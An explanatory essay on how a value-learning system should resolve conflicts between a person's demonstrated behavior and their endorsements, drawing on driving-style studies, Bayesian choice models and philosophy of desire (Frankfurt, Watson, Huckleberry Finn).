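# When a Person's Demonstrations and Endorsements Conflict: Which a Value Learner Should Follow

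## Two kinds of evidence about what a person wants

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from evidence about that person, and acts on the inference. Sometimes the evidence conflicts. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have praised the toast only to impress her friends, in which case her words are misleading. Or she may be trying to eat healthily and giving in to cake in weak moments, in which case her eating is misleading. A household robot deciding what to make her would hear and see the same things in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart from that evidence alone.

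The term "value learner" comes from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which uses it for agents that don't know at first what they should maximize and learn it as they go. The definition requires the designer to give the agent an idea of what counts as evidence, and deciding what counts is most of the problem for Alice's robot.

### Showing, approving and describing

Alice's meals are demonstrations. A demonstration is a person's own behavior in a task, which the learner treats as evidence of what that person wants. The person doesn't have to be trying to teach. A driver's ordinary commute can serve as a demonstration, and so can a deliberate attempt to steer a robot arm along the right path.

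An endorsement is a person's approval of behavior that someone or something else produced and showed them. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) distinguish demonstrations from preference queries by who generates the behavior. In a demonstration the person operates the robot to produce a movement, while in a preference query the robot performs two or more movements and the person picks a favorite. Scoring a single behavior out of 100 or answering yes or no to it is also an endorsement.

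What Alice says about toast is a stated preference, a description in words of what she wants that doesn't judge any particular behavior. It is neither a demonstration nor an endorsement. To give an endorsement, she would have to be shown a plate of toast and judge it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the difference precise by modeling many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options. When a person compares two robot movements, the options are those two movements, and the learner knows exactly which one the person chose. When a person gives an instruction, the learner must first work out which movements the words cover. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies "Do not go into the water", but that is presumably not what the speaker had in mind. Stated preferences always need this extra step of interpretation.

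People's descriptions of what they want can also differ from what they endorse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed records of 1,396 people who first rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favor answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which weren't in the survey, were at least as strongly associated with participants' scores as those text measures.

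The usual terms, "stated" and "revealed" preferences, obscure this distinction because researchers disagree about which one covers endorsements. Chen and colleagues call scores given to answers on the screen "revealed". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter with 806 users, asked people what they thought of tweets from their own timelines and called the replies "stated", though both studies collected endorsements. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), "stated" refers to coins that participants allotted to posts from a fixed budget, and "revealed" refers to the posts they engaged with in a mock feed.

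It is therefore easy to use a finding about one signal to support a claim about another. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. An AI that saw only the past choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices, compared with 71% for an AI that saw only the instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. This is decent evidence that people struggle to put their preferences into words. It is not evidence against endorsements, because the 71% came from written instructions, not from people's judgments of lotteries the AI had picked. The experiment also scored both AIs on people's later choices, and a robot that always serves Alice cake does very well by that standard. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing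 Assistance* (2026), which compares people's stated reasons for wanting help with email against the help they actually chose, is also about descriptions.

### From behavior to a reward function

A record of demonstrations isn't enough for a learner to act on them in new situations, so the standard approach is to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe it as inverting a model of choice, in which the learner models how a person with given wants would choose, then reasons backwards from the person's choices to their wants.

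The most common model of choice says that people usually take the better option, and more reliably so when it is better by a wide margin. If cake is worth r(cake) to Alice and toast is worth r(toast), then

P(cake) = e^(β·r(cake)) / (e^(β·r(cake)) + e^(β·r(toast))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·d)),

where d is the difference r(cake) − r(toast). The number β is the reliability of the signal, meaning how strongly it tracks what the person wants. At β = 0 Alice picks at random whatever she likes. If cake is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2, and as β grows without limit she never slips. Small differences produce near coin-flips: at β = 1, an option that is better by 0.1 wins only 52% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues give a case where this bites. A car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour will learn almost nothing from the answer.

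The robot can also run the formula backwards, from Alice's choices to her preferences. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that cake is worth 1 more to Alice than toast or 1 less, and starts out thinking them equally likely. At β = 1, seeing her choose cake once makes it 73% confident that she prefers cake. After ten meals, nine of them cake, the odds are e^8 to 1, or about 3,000 to 1. If the designer had set β at 0.1, the same ten meals would give odds of only about 2.2 to 1.

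This matters because most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a wrong value can bias what the learner infers or make it discard information. The choices in this example can't determine β, because it appears in the formula only multiplied by d. Choosing cake at nine meals out of ten fits a difference of 2.2 at β = 1 exactly as well as a difference of 1.1 at β = 2.

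A low β also represents failings as random slips, so it does not describe a person who gives in to the same temptation every afternoon. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

(Notation varies between papers. Evans and colleagues write α for the same quantity. *Showing versus Doing* uses the inverse, λ, so that 0 means perfect choice and large values mean random choice; to convert, take β = 1/λ.)

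Endorsements fit the same formula. The person chooses among the behaviors shown, and the learner can give those choices a separate β from the one for demonstrations. The two kinds of evidence differ in their sets of options. A choice between two movements carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration is implicitly a choice among everything the person could have done, so it rules out many more reward functions, but the learner has to guess what those options were. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess leads to wrong inferences. If Alice never had an avocado in the house, her ten meals are not evidence about whether she wants avocado toast.

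### How the two come to disagree

The conflict tends to surface late. Someone demonstrates a task, a learner infers a reward function, a system optimizes that function, and the person sees the result and dislikes it.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested both kinds of evidence with 15 people and a real robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it twice, once with five demonstrations given through a keyboard, and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 questions about which movements they preferred. They then judged the robot's behavior in a rearranged workspace. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. The inferred reward function often put too much weight on avoiding collisions, and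 in one of the new layouts the block stood closer to the arm, so staying away scored higher than reaching the goal. Participants judged the robot trained with preference questions significantly better at the task.

No participant had demonstrated refusing to reach for the goal. They gave only a few demonstrations, which were clumsy, and several people complained about the controls. Their disapproval conflicted with the reward function a learner had inferred from those demonstrations, but perhaps not with anything they meant to show.

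Demonstrations can also leave things out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the path passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but swings it uncomfortably close to the laptop. The demonstrations did not show whether the laptop was unimportant or the person had too much else to attend to. In the formula's terms, a reward weight near zero and a β near zero for that feature produce the same pattern in the data.

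Demonstrations and endorsements can also conflict when the learner reads the demonstrations correctly but the person prefers something else. Driving is the standard example. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. Such drivers would judge a car that copied them faithfully to be worse than one that drove more defensively.

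### Four possible responses

A designer whose learner faces such a disagreement can do one of four things.

1. Follow the demonstrations. The robot bakes a cake and the car drives the way its owner drives. This treats what people do as the better guide to what they want, and treats their approval of something else as noise, politeness or a passing mood.

2. Follow the endorsement. The car drives in the style its owner picked as a passenger, and the robot makes toast if Alice approves of toast when she gets it. Language models already learn largely this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward function from people's choices between model outputs. Palan and colleagues offer two reasons for trusting such choices over demonstrations: picking between two movements is easier than producing one with an awkward controller, and the person is reacting to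 the robot's behavior, which is the thing the designer wants to get right.

3. Combine them. If the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed, the learner can multiply their probabilities together, as Jeon and colleagues propose. A common practical version trains on demonstrations first and then refines the result with preferences, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). How a real conflict comes out depends heavily on β. Say Alice's ten meals favor cake by e^8 to 1, and she then picks toast over cake in three comparisons the robot sets up. With β = 2 for the comparisons, cake still wins by about 7 to 1. With β = 3, toast wins by nearly 3 to 1. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who worry that at least one source in such a clash is confidently wrong, built a method that retreats to a broader range of possible reward functions.

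4. Hold off and ask. The robot puts off the choice, or the part of it that would be hard to undo, and gathers more evidence. In the coffee example the robot names the feature it is unsure about, distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. A sequel by the same group, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, argues that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to show the robot what they want. Their robot instead displays two movements that differ in the doubtful feature and asks which is better. In simulation this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. Asking costs the person time, though, and the reply is itself another demonstration or endorsement, so the designer still has to decide how far to trust it.

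## Check that the conflict is real

A designer has to choose between demonstrations and endorsements only if the two disagree about the same thing. A much-cited experiment with 15 people found evidence that drivers' demonstrations and endorsements do disagree in this way. Later studies have partly supported and partly contradicted that finding.

### The same person as driver and passenger

Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator and return on a later day as passengers. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes around a slow car or turning left at a light. In the second session, automated cars performed some of these tasks, grouped into four tests. One car replayed the student's own driving and another replayed a different student's. A third followed an aggressive style and a fourth followed a defensive style, both prepared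 by the researchers. After each test, the student rated every car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The students didn't know that one of the cars drove like them. People in a pilot had recognized themselves from the jitter that the oversensitive steering produced, so the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, adjusted the controls, and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble.

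The researchers scored each driving style's defensiveness by averaging measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. On average, the style students rated highest was more defensive than their own (p = .012, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 1% of the time if there were no real difference). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one test.

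Students also tended to prefer the style they thought was closest to their own driving, and between 80 and 93% gave it their top rating on each test. The defensiveness of the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs correlated at .86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But between 46 and 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between perceived and actual defensiveness was only .40. (Guessing among four cars would be wrong 75% of the time, so they had some ability to recognize their own style.) Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive.

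### How much the experiment shows

"Nine of 15" is a weaker result than it sounds, because the other six students gave their own car the top rating, alone or tied, on all four tests. Someone who picked one car at random each time would do that once in 256 attempts. A large minority therefore seems to have liked their own driving without knowing it was theirs.

The p-value is also too low. The analysis treated each person's rating on each test as independent, which gave about 60 data points from 15 people. Ratings from one person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. The students were mostly under 25, and they watched a projection screen from a table that didn't move, which may have weakened their sense of speed.

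The fixed choice of cars causes a further problem. The shift toward caution was significant in only two of the four tests, and in both the defensive car was much more cautious than nearly all the students. A student who wanted slightly more room than they usually left could only choose a car that left far more, which would have inflated the average shift toward caution. In the test where a slowing car forced a lane change, the average shifted toward aggression. Several students had driven more cautiously there than the "defensive" car did, so choosing that car counted as a preference for more aggressive driving. One of these students, riding in a replay of their own driving, said that it left more room than they would have. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned which of a few styles people liked best rather than which style people wanted.

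This is good evidence that some people don't want a copy of their own driving, but we can infer little from it about how many people feel this way or how much more caution they would like.

### Later studies

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a repeat with better equipment. The simulator moved with the car, and 32 German drivers completed the study. They steered along a winding rural road while software controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded them while they thought they were getting to know the route. The drivers then rode along the same road in four styles: a replay of their own steering, a passive style, a sporty style, and one that kept to the center of the lane. For comfort, they rated the passive style 8.40 out of 10, their own driving 7.06, and the sporty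 style 5.80. Only 18% clearly recognized the replay.

This agrees with Basu and colleagues, but some of the gap could reflect a dislike of clumsy steering rather than a preference for caution. Half of the participants had never driven a simulator before, and the replay included any mistakes they made while getting used to it. The other styles came from a controller that doesn't make such mistakes.

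In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people adjust an automated car themselves instead of choosing from a fixed menu, also in a moving simulator. The adjusted cars drove more slowly and smoothly than the same people did manually, left longer gaps, and stayed closer to the center of the lane. People could adjust settings such as following distance and acceleration but apparently not position within the lane, so the better centering may have come from the software rather than their preferences. Everyone also drove manually first, so the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of the order.

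The largest sample in this group comes from a survey of 352 people by Craig and Nojoumian at Florida Atlantic University, described in Galoustian (2021), *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* They asked people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to handle the same situations. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched them. The survey compares a stated preference about an imagined car with people's own account of how they drive, and Basu's students were poor judges of their own driving.

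Other results favor people's own driving style. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues, 2022), 24 regular drivers rode in a moving simulator and pressed buttons to show what they liked and disliked. A replay of their own drive got more positive feedback than any of three other controllers, but the difference was statistically significant only for the fastest one. So people may be about as happy with a slower, careful car as with their own driving.

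Averages can also hide opposite preferences. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model to copy each of 24 people's highway driving, then made the copy more cautious or more aggressive than that person. Because the shift was relative to each person, the "defensive" car was not less defensive than its passenger. More than 25% of participants preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than 20% preferred the aggressive version. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 drivers compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own style, but not all did, and not in every situation.

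Most of this work took place in simulators, but *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) studied 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a German motorway. The participants drove the outward leg as they liked, and the researchers asked them to drive back the way they would want an automated car to drive. Their average score went from 0.38 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .272). They then rode the same route as passengers in a defensive car that averaged 0.18, with a safety driver at the wheel, and 26 of the 42 named its style as one they would want.

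The 26 is not a count of people whose demonstrations and endorsements disagree. Participants could name several styles, including their own, and for 23 of the 42, the car already drove about as they did.

Vasile and colleagues also report that passengers whose own style was similar to the car's found it more comfortable than passengers who drove more aggressively did (2.26 against 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3). This seems to favor copying the driver, but it compares different people in the same car. Nobody rode in a copy of their own driving, so the result can't show that the more aggressive drivers would have preferred one.

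Researchers disagree about what this literature shows. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* describes studies as converging on the benefits of imitating the driver, whereas Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, call the research inconclusive. Basu and colleagues questioned the assumption that people expect a car's style to resemble their own habits, but engineers still build on it, as in *STAGE* (2026), a method for adjusting how aggressively an automated car drives.

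The studies are best described as inconclusive. Passengers often dislike fast or sporty automated driving, and many are happy with a car that drives more cautiously than they do. But the studies support neither making every car more defensive than its owner nor copying the owner's driving.

### What a preference for a more cautious car could mean

Suppose a particular driver reliably approves of a car that drives more cautiously than they do. There are at least three possible explanations, and the learner should respond differently to each.

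The passenger may have noticed how each car drove, thought about it, and wanted the more careful one. If so, their own driving falls short of what they want, perhaps because of haste or habit, and the learner should follow the endorsement. Basu takes a similar view in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, which develops ways to learn a driving style from people's comparisons without using demonstrations. But the students had little to consider, because each ride lasted a few minutes and a cautious car didn't make anyone late for work.

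The passenger may instead have picked the car that matched their self-image. Someone who thinks of themselves as a careful driver sees a car driving carefully, mistakes its style for their own, and approves of it. The approval is then evidence of how this person likes to see themselves, but may be weak evidence of how they want to travel. The gap between the two correlations, .86 and .40, fits this explanation well.

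It also fits the reverse order of events. A passenger might enjoy a ride and then, because they think well of their own driving, assume that the car drives like them. In that case the endorsement is sound and the misidentification does no harm. Basu and colleagues collected both ratings in the same interview, so we can't tell from their data which came first. Schrum and colleagues found that people also trusted a car more when they perceived it as similar to themselves, but the correlation was weak (.16) and leaves the order equally unclear. Telling some passengers which car drives like them before they rate it would help to separate the two explanations.

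Or there may be no conflict, because driving and being driven are different activities. Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles*, point out that once a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a passenger. A driver knows when they are about to brake and can react if the gap ahead closes, while a passenger has to wait to see what the car does. Following one second behind a truck is therefore a different outcome when a machine drives than when the person does, and a reward function can give the two outcomes different values without inconsistency.

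This explanation has some direct support. Participants in a study by Vasile and colleagues rated their driving as sportier when asked how a co-driver would describe it than when describing it themselves (2.90 against 2.62 on a five-point scale). The Florida survey fits too, since people who trusted the technology didn't ask for extra caution. If the explanation is right, the learner doesn't have to choose between the signals. It can drive defensively when it is in control and leave the person's own style alone when they drive.

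A difference in role explains much of the evidence without assuming that anyone is mistaken about what they want, so a designer should rule it out before treating the disagreement as a conflict. But it doesn't explain why a fifth of Schrum's participants preferred a car that drove more aggressively than they did. It also doesn't explain why Vasile's participants drove as usual when asked to show how they wanted to be driven, unless people find it hard to imagine being a passenger while driving.

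### A checklist

A disagreement between a demonstration and an endorsement is a real conflict if it meets five conditions.

1. Both signals come from the same person. A group's average can shift toward caution even if many of its members want a copy of their own driving, as six of Basu's students seem to have done. A finding that cautious drivers like cautious cars, like the one on the German motorway, doesn't reveal what any individual would choose if offered both. The learner needs this owner's driving and this owner's ratings.

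2. The person had the same role both times. One way to arrange this is to collect demonstrations while the car is driving. Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, recorded each time a driver overrode an automatic speed control with a pedal, and adjusted the car's speed at that place for the next trip. An override is a demonstration, but it concerns how the person wants the car to drive, which a recording of their manual driving does not. In a simulator test with 43 people, satisfaction rose and the overrides became less frequent. The system didn't copy the overrides exactly. It averaged them with the car's original speed, because people tend to react late and then overdo the correction.

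3. The situation was the same. In Basu's experiment the gap between own and preferred style differed significantly from one test to another. Weather matters too: Haselberger's participants rated the sporty style 6.25 for comfort on a clear day and 5.34 in the rain. Even situations that look alike to an engineer may not be alike to the driver. Schwager and colleagues cite research on real commutes in which people consistently intervened at a few particular curves but not at comparable ones. A demonstration from one curve may therefore not conflict with an endorsement from another.

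4. The person had the same options. People can't approve a car that nobody offers them, and they can't demonstrate a maneuver that traffic or awkward controls prevent. A fair comparison would include an unlabeled copy of the person's own driving, with the simulator's wobble removed, and versions that are slightly more cautious and slightly more aggressive. If the only alternative to the copy is an extremely careful car, choosing it shows which of the two is better but not how far the person wants to move.

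5. The difference is larger than the person's own inconsistency. Nobody drives identically twice. Käthner (2017), presenting work from the same project as the 35-driver comparison, showed the paths of 25 overtaking maneuvers by one driver in one situation. That kind of repetition gives the designer something to measure a gap against. Basu's students drove the course once and rated each car once per test, so it isn't known whether they would have made the same choices the following week.

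The last condition is the easiest to skip, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a driver leaves an average of 1.4 seconds to the car ahead over 25 trips, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds from trip to trip. As a passenger they settle on 1.8 seconds, and their choices as a passenger vary by the same amount. After a single ride, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3²/25 + 0.3²/1) ≈ 0.31 seconds.

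The observed gap of 0.4 seconds is only 1.3 times the standard error, so the passenger might just have been in a cautious mood. If they average 1.8 seconds over nine rides, the standard error falls to √(0.3²/25 + 0.3²/9) ≈ 0.12 seconds. The same gap is then more than three times the standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Choices between cars also need to be repeated. If a passenger picks the cautious car over the unlabeled copy in six comparisons out of ten, that is weak evidence of a preference, because random choice would favor the cautious car at least that often 38% of the time. For nine out of ten, the figure is about 1%.

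Alice's case meets only some of these conditions so far. The same person talks about toast and eats cake, and she would be the one eating either food, so a change of role can't explain the disagreement. But she has only described toast, not endorsed it. She may have been thinking of breakfast when she praised it, whereas she eats most of the cake at four in the afternoon. There may also have been no avocado in the house. Her robot could find out by offering both foods at the same time of day for a few weeks. On some of those days, it could serve her one of them itself and ask whether it chose well. The conflict is real if she keeps taking cake when she serves herself but keeps approving when the robot brings her toast.

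## Decide what the learner is meant to be right about

Suppose Alice's case meets every condition on the checklist. The designer still can't say when her approval of toast should override her eating of cake without first choosing a standard, an account of what would make the robot right about her. If what Alice wants is whatever she takes from the counter, her eating can't be wrong, so her approval of toast can't correct it. If what she wants is what she would choose after thinking it over, her approval and her eating are both evidence, and either could mislead.

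Economists, philosophers and psychologists have defended four main standards, which can give different verdicts on Alice.

### Whatever the person chooses

Economists have traditionally used choice itself as the standard. Under Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a person prefers cake to toast if they pick cake when they could have had toast. Some economists think choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take the more austere view that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. This view is appealing because nobody gets to overrule Alice in the name of what she "really" wants. Some economists would instead measure well-being directly, though Bernheim argues that this has serious conceptual difficulties of its own.

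The usual objection is that behavior reflects much besides what people care about. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Judged by behavior alone, a person who scrolls compulsively through a social media feed is getting what they want.

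When demonstrations and endorsements conflict, there is also the problem that both are choices, so respect for choice doesn't settle which to follow. Someone who follows a truck closely when driving but picks the cautious car as a passenger has made a choice each time. The designer needs a further rule about which choices count.

### Choices made under good conditions

Bernheim and Rangel offer such a rule. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as which option is the default and when the person decides. These conditions may affect what the person picks, but someone choosing on their behalf should ignore them. One option is then unambiguously better than a second only if the person never picks the second when both are available.

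They suggest testing whether a feature is ancillary by asking whether it would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the car, but the moment of choosing is ancillary because it concerns the chooser. Hunger counts as part of the outcome, since it affects what eating is like. So if Alice picks toast when she is a little hungry and cake when she is very hungry, her choices don't conflict. They do conflict if she picks toast at breakfast for her four o'clock snack, then picks cake for that snack at four.

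If both of those choices count, neither food is unambiguously better and the robot gets no guidance, which Bernheim and Rangel accept. Alice's choices can't show which of the two to trust. Some people would trust the choice at breakfast because she makes it away from temptation, and others would trust the choice at four because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them.

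The method gives more guidance once the designer excludes choices in which the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel would allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify such cases. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made around those cues shouldn't count. If the smell of baking did something similar to Alice, her choice to eat cake in the afternoon shouldn't count either. Her saying that she had misread the label would also be a reason to exclude the choice. Regret alone probably wouldn't be, because it doesn't show that she misunderstood anything.

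They are also wary of following whatever the person does most often. Alice may choose cake at nine meals in ten only because she usually decides at four in the afternoon, and she may decide best in the rarer situation.

Edelman and colleagues object that nothing in a record of choices determines which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough, so those judgments must come from elsewhere. The objection is fair, and Bernheim and Rangel partly concede it. They expect analysts to differ on these judgments, and claim only that their framework makes clear where the disagreement lies.

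### What the person would want on reflection

Philosophers have more often asked what a person would want if they were better informed. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, writing in the 1980s, asked instead what a fully informed version of the person would want their actual self to want. The difference matters because knowledge can change tastes. An Alice who had tried every food might be bored by both cake and toast, but she could still advise the Alice who hasn't.

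Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. Whether a system may act on its own estimate of such wishes is a separate question, one of deference.

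Harry Frankfurt's account relies on the structure of a person's desires rather than on extra information. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to refrain. One, the unwilling addict, hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to refrain. This is a higher-order desire, meaning a desire about which desires to act on. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire they act on. For Frankfurt, the unwilling addict has made the desire to refrain more truly their own, so they can say that they take the drug against their will. If Alice relates to cake as the unwilling addict relates to the drug, her approval of toast has a better claim to represent her than her eating does.

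But reflection may not lead to a single answer. Charles Taylor, in another essay in the collection, uses cake as an example. A person who overeats can see the problem as one of dignity, because their appetites degrade them, or as one of quantity, because too much cake raises their cholesterol and spoils other pleasures. Taylor thinks the interpretation a person adopts partly shapes what the cake means to them. Alice could reflect carefully in either way. If she cared about dignity, she might want to give up cake altogether, while concern about her cholesterol might lead her to eat a smaller slice.

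A reflective preference is also different from an aspirational preference, which is what a person wants to become inclined to choose. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew how the craving felt. He wants to feel inclined to take the drug, so he has an aspirational preference for it. But he doesn't want to take it, and may even make sure he can't, so his reflective preference is to abstain. A learner that gave him the drug might satisfy none of his desires. Similarly, if Alice approves of toast because she hopes to come to enjoy it, the robot could help her acquire the taste without concluding that she wants toast today.

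### Preferences that form when someone asks

The other three standards assume there is something to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. One gamble might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose to play the safer gamble but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. They seemed to work out a preference when asked, and the form of the question affected the result.

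Other findings support this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

On this view, Alice might form one preference when she eats and another when she expresses approval, with no underlying preference that either could misrepresent. A designer who overrides one with the other would then be choosing which situation to favor, and it would be misleading to present that choice as a discovery about Alice.

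Some preferences stay the same however the question is asked. Bernheim and Rangel also observe that theories of inconsistent choice generally start from patterns with a good deal of underlying order. The designer can find out how far the problem extends by asking the same thing in several ways. It is reasonable to treat Alice's approval of toast as evidence of something stable if it survives many wordings on many different days, but if it disappears when the robot rewords the question, it isn't strong enough to override anything.

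### Does reflection deserve its authority?

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks what gives a higher-order desire authority over other desires. The question applies to Alice, because many people's first instinct is to side with her considered view against her afternoon habits. A higher-order desire is itself only a desire, so it adds one more competing desire to the conflict. A person could also be a wanton about their higher-order desires, not caring which of them won. A still higher desire could settle the matter, but it would raise the same question.

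Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He argued that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. He also argued that if commitment is what ends the regress, a person can commit directly to a course of action, and higher-order desires are unnecessary.

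*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes Frankfurt's reply, which was an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. In later work Frankfurt relied on satisfaction, by which he meant having no tendency to change one's state of mind.

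The analogy explains why a person may stop reflecting, but it doesn't show that they have reached the right answer. Someone who misread a figure at the start will get the same wrong sum every time. Peeters also reports David Velleman's objection that when people identify with some of their motives, they may be mistaking a flattering self-image for themselves. Basu's students may have done the same when they chose among the cars. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt eventually stopped equating identification with approval and held that people can identify with a desire they don't endorse. His later theory therefore gives a designer little reason to follow endorsements in particular.

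Bernheim and Rangel find a similar regress in economics. A designer can't settle the matter by asking Alice which of her choices should count, because her answer is another choice. The designer could then ask whether that choice should count, and so on, with "no logical stopping point". If Alice answers in advance, she answers at a distance from the cake, so she can't neutrally decide whether distance improves her judgment.

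Reflection still matters. Watson's alternative distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash a racquet into an opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends they would say make up a good life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. On this view, considered judgments have authority because of what they are about and the conditions in which people make them. An endorsement has some of that authority if the person was calm, informed and honest with themselves, but much less if they tapped a thumbs-up while getting out of the car.

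### Huckleberry Finn

Even a calm and honest judgment can be worse than the behavior it condemns. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy from the slaveholding South who travels with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck sincerely believes that he ought to turn Jim in. But when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for it.

Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats this as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. His other examples include Heinrich Himmler, whose principles defeated whatever sympathy he felt. Nomy Arpaly, who also discusses Huck in *Moral Worth* (2002), gives him more credit. She thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person by spending time with him, and acts on this even though he can't put it into words. Philosophers call such cases inverse akrasia (akrasia is weakness of will), which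 *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* defines as doing the right thing for the right reasons despite a considered judgment that it is wrong. According to Metapsychology's review of her later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly argues that it can even be rational to act against one's own best judgment. The reviewer adds that this seems true when the judgment rests on ignorance or bias.

James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim, and *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett against this. A value learner needs to know whether Huck's act or his judgment is the better evidence of what he cares about, not how much praise he deserves. On Arpaly's reading, the act is the better evidence. A learner that watched Huck on the raft would discover a concern for Jim that he would have called a failing.

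Huck's case counts against treating a person's current considered opinion as their reflective preference, but it doesn't show that reflective preference is the wrong standard. Readers call Huck's act better by their own moral standards, and a learner trying to find out what Huck wants can't simply adopt those. Brandt and Railton would also look beyond his present judgment. If Huck lost the false beliefs he grew up with, he would probably approve of what he did. More time to think wouldn't have helped him, because he would have reasoned from the same false beliefs and become surer of the wrong answer.

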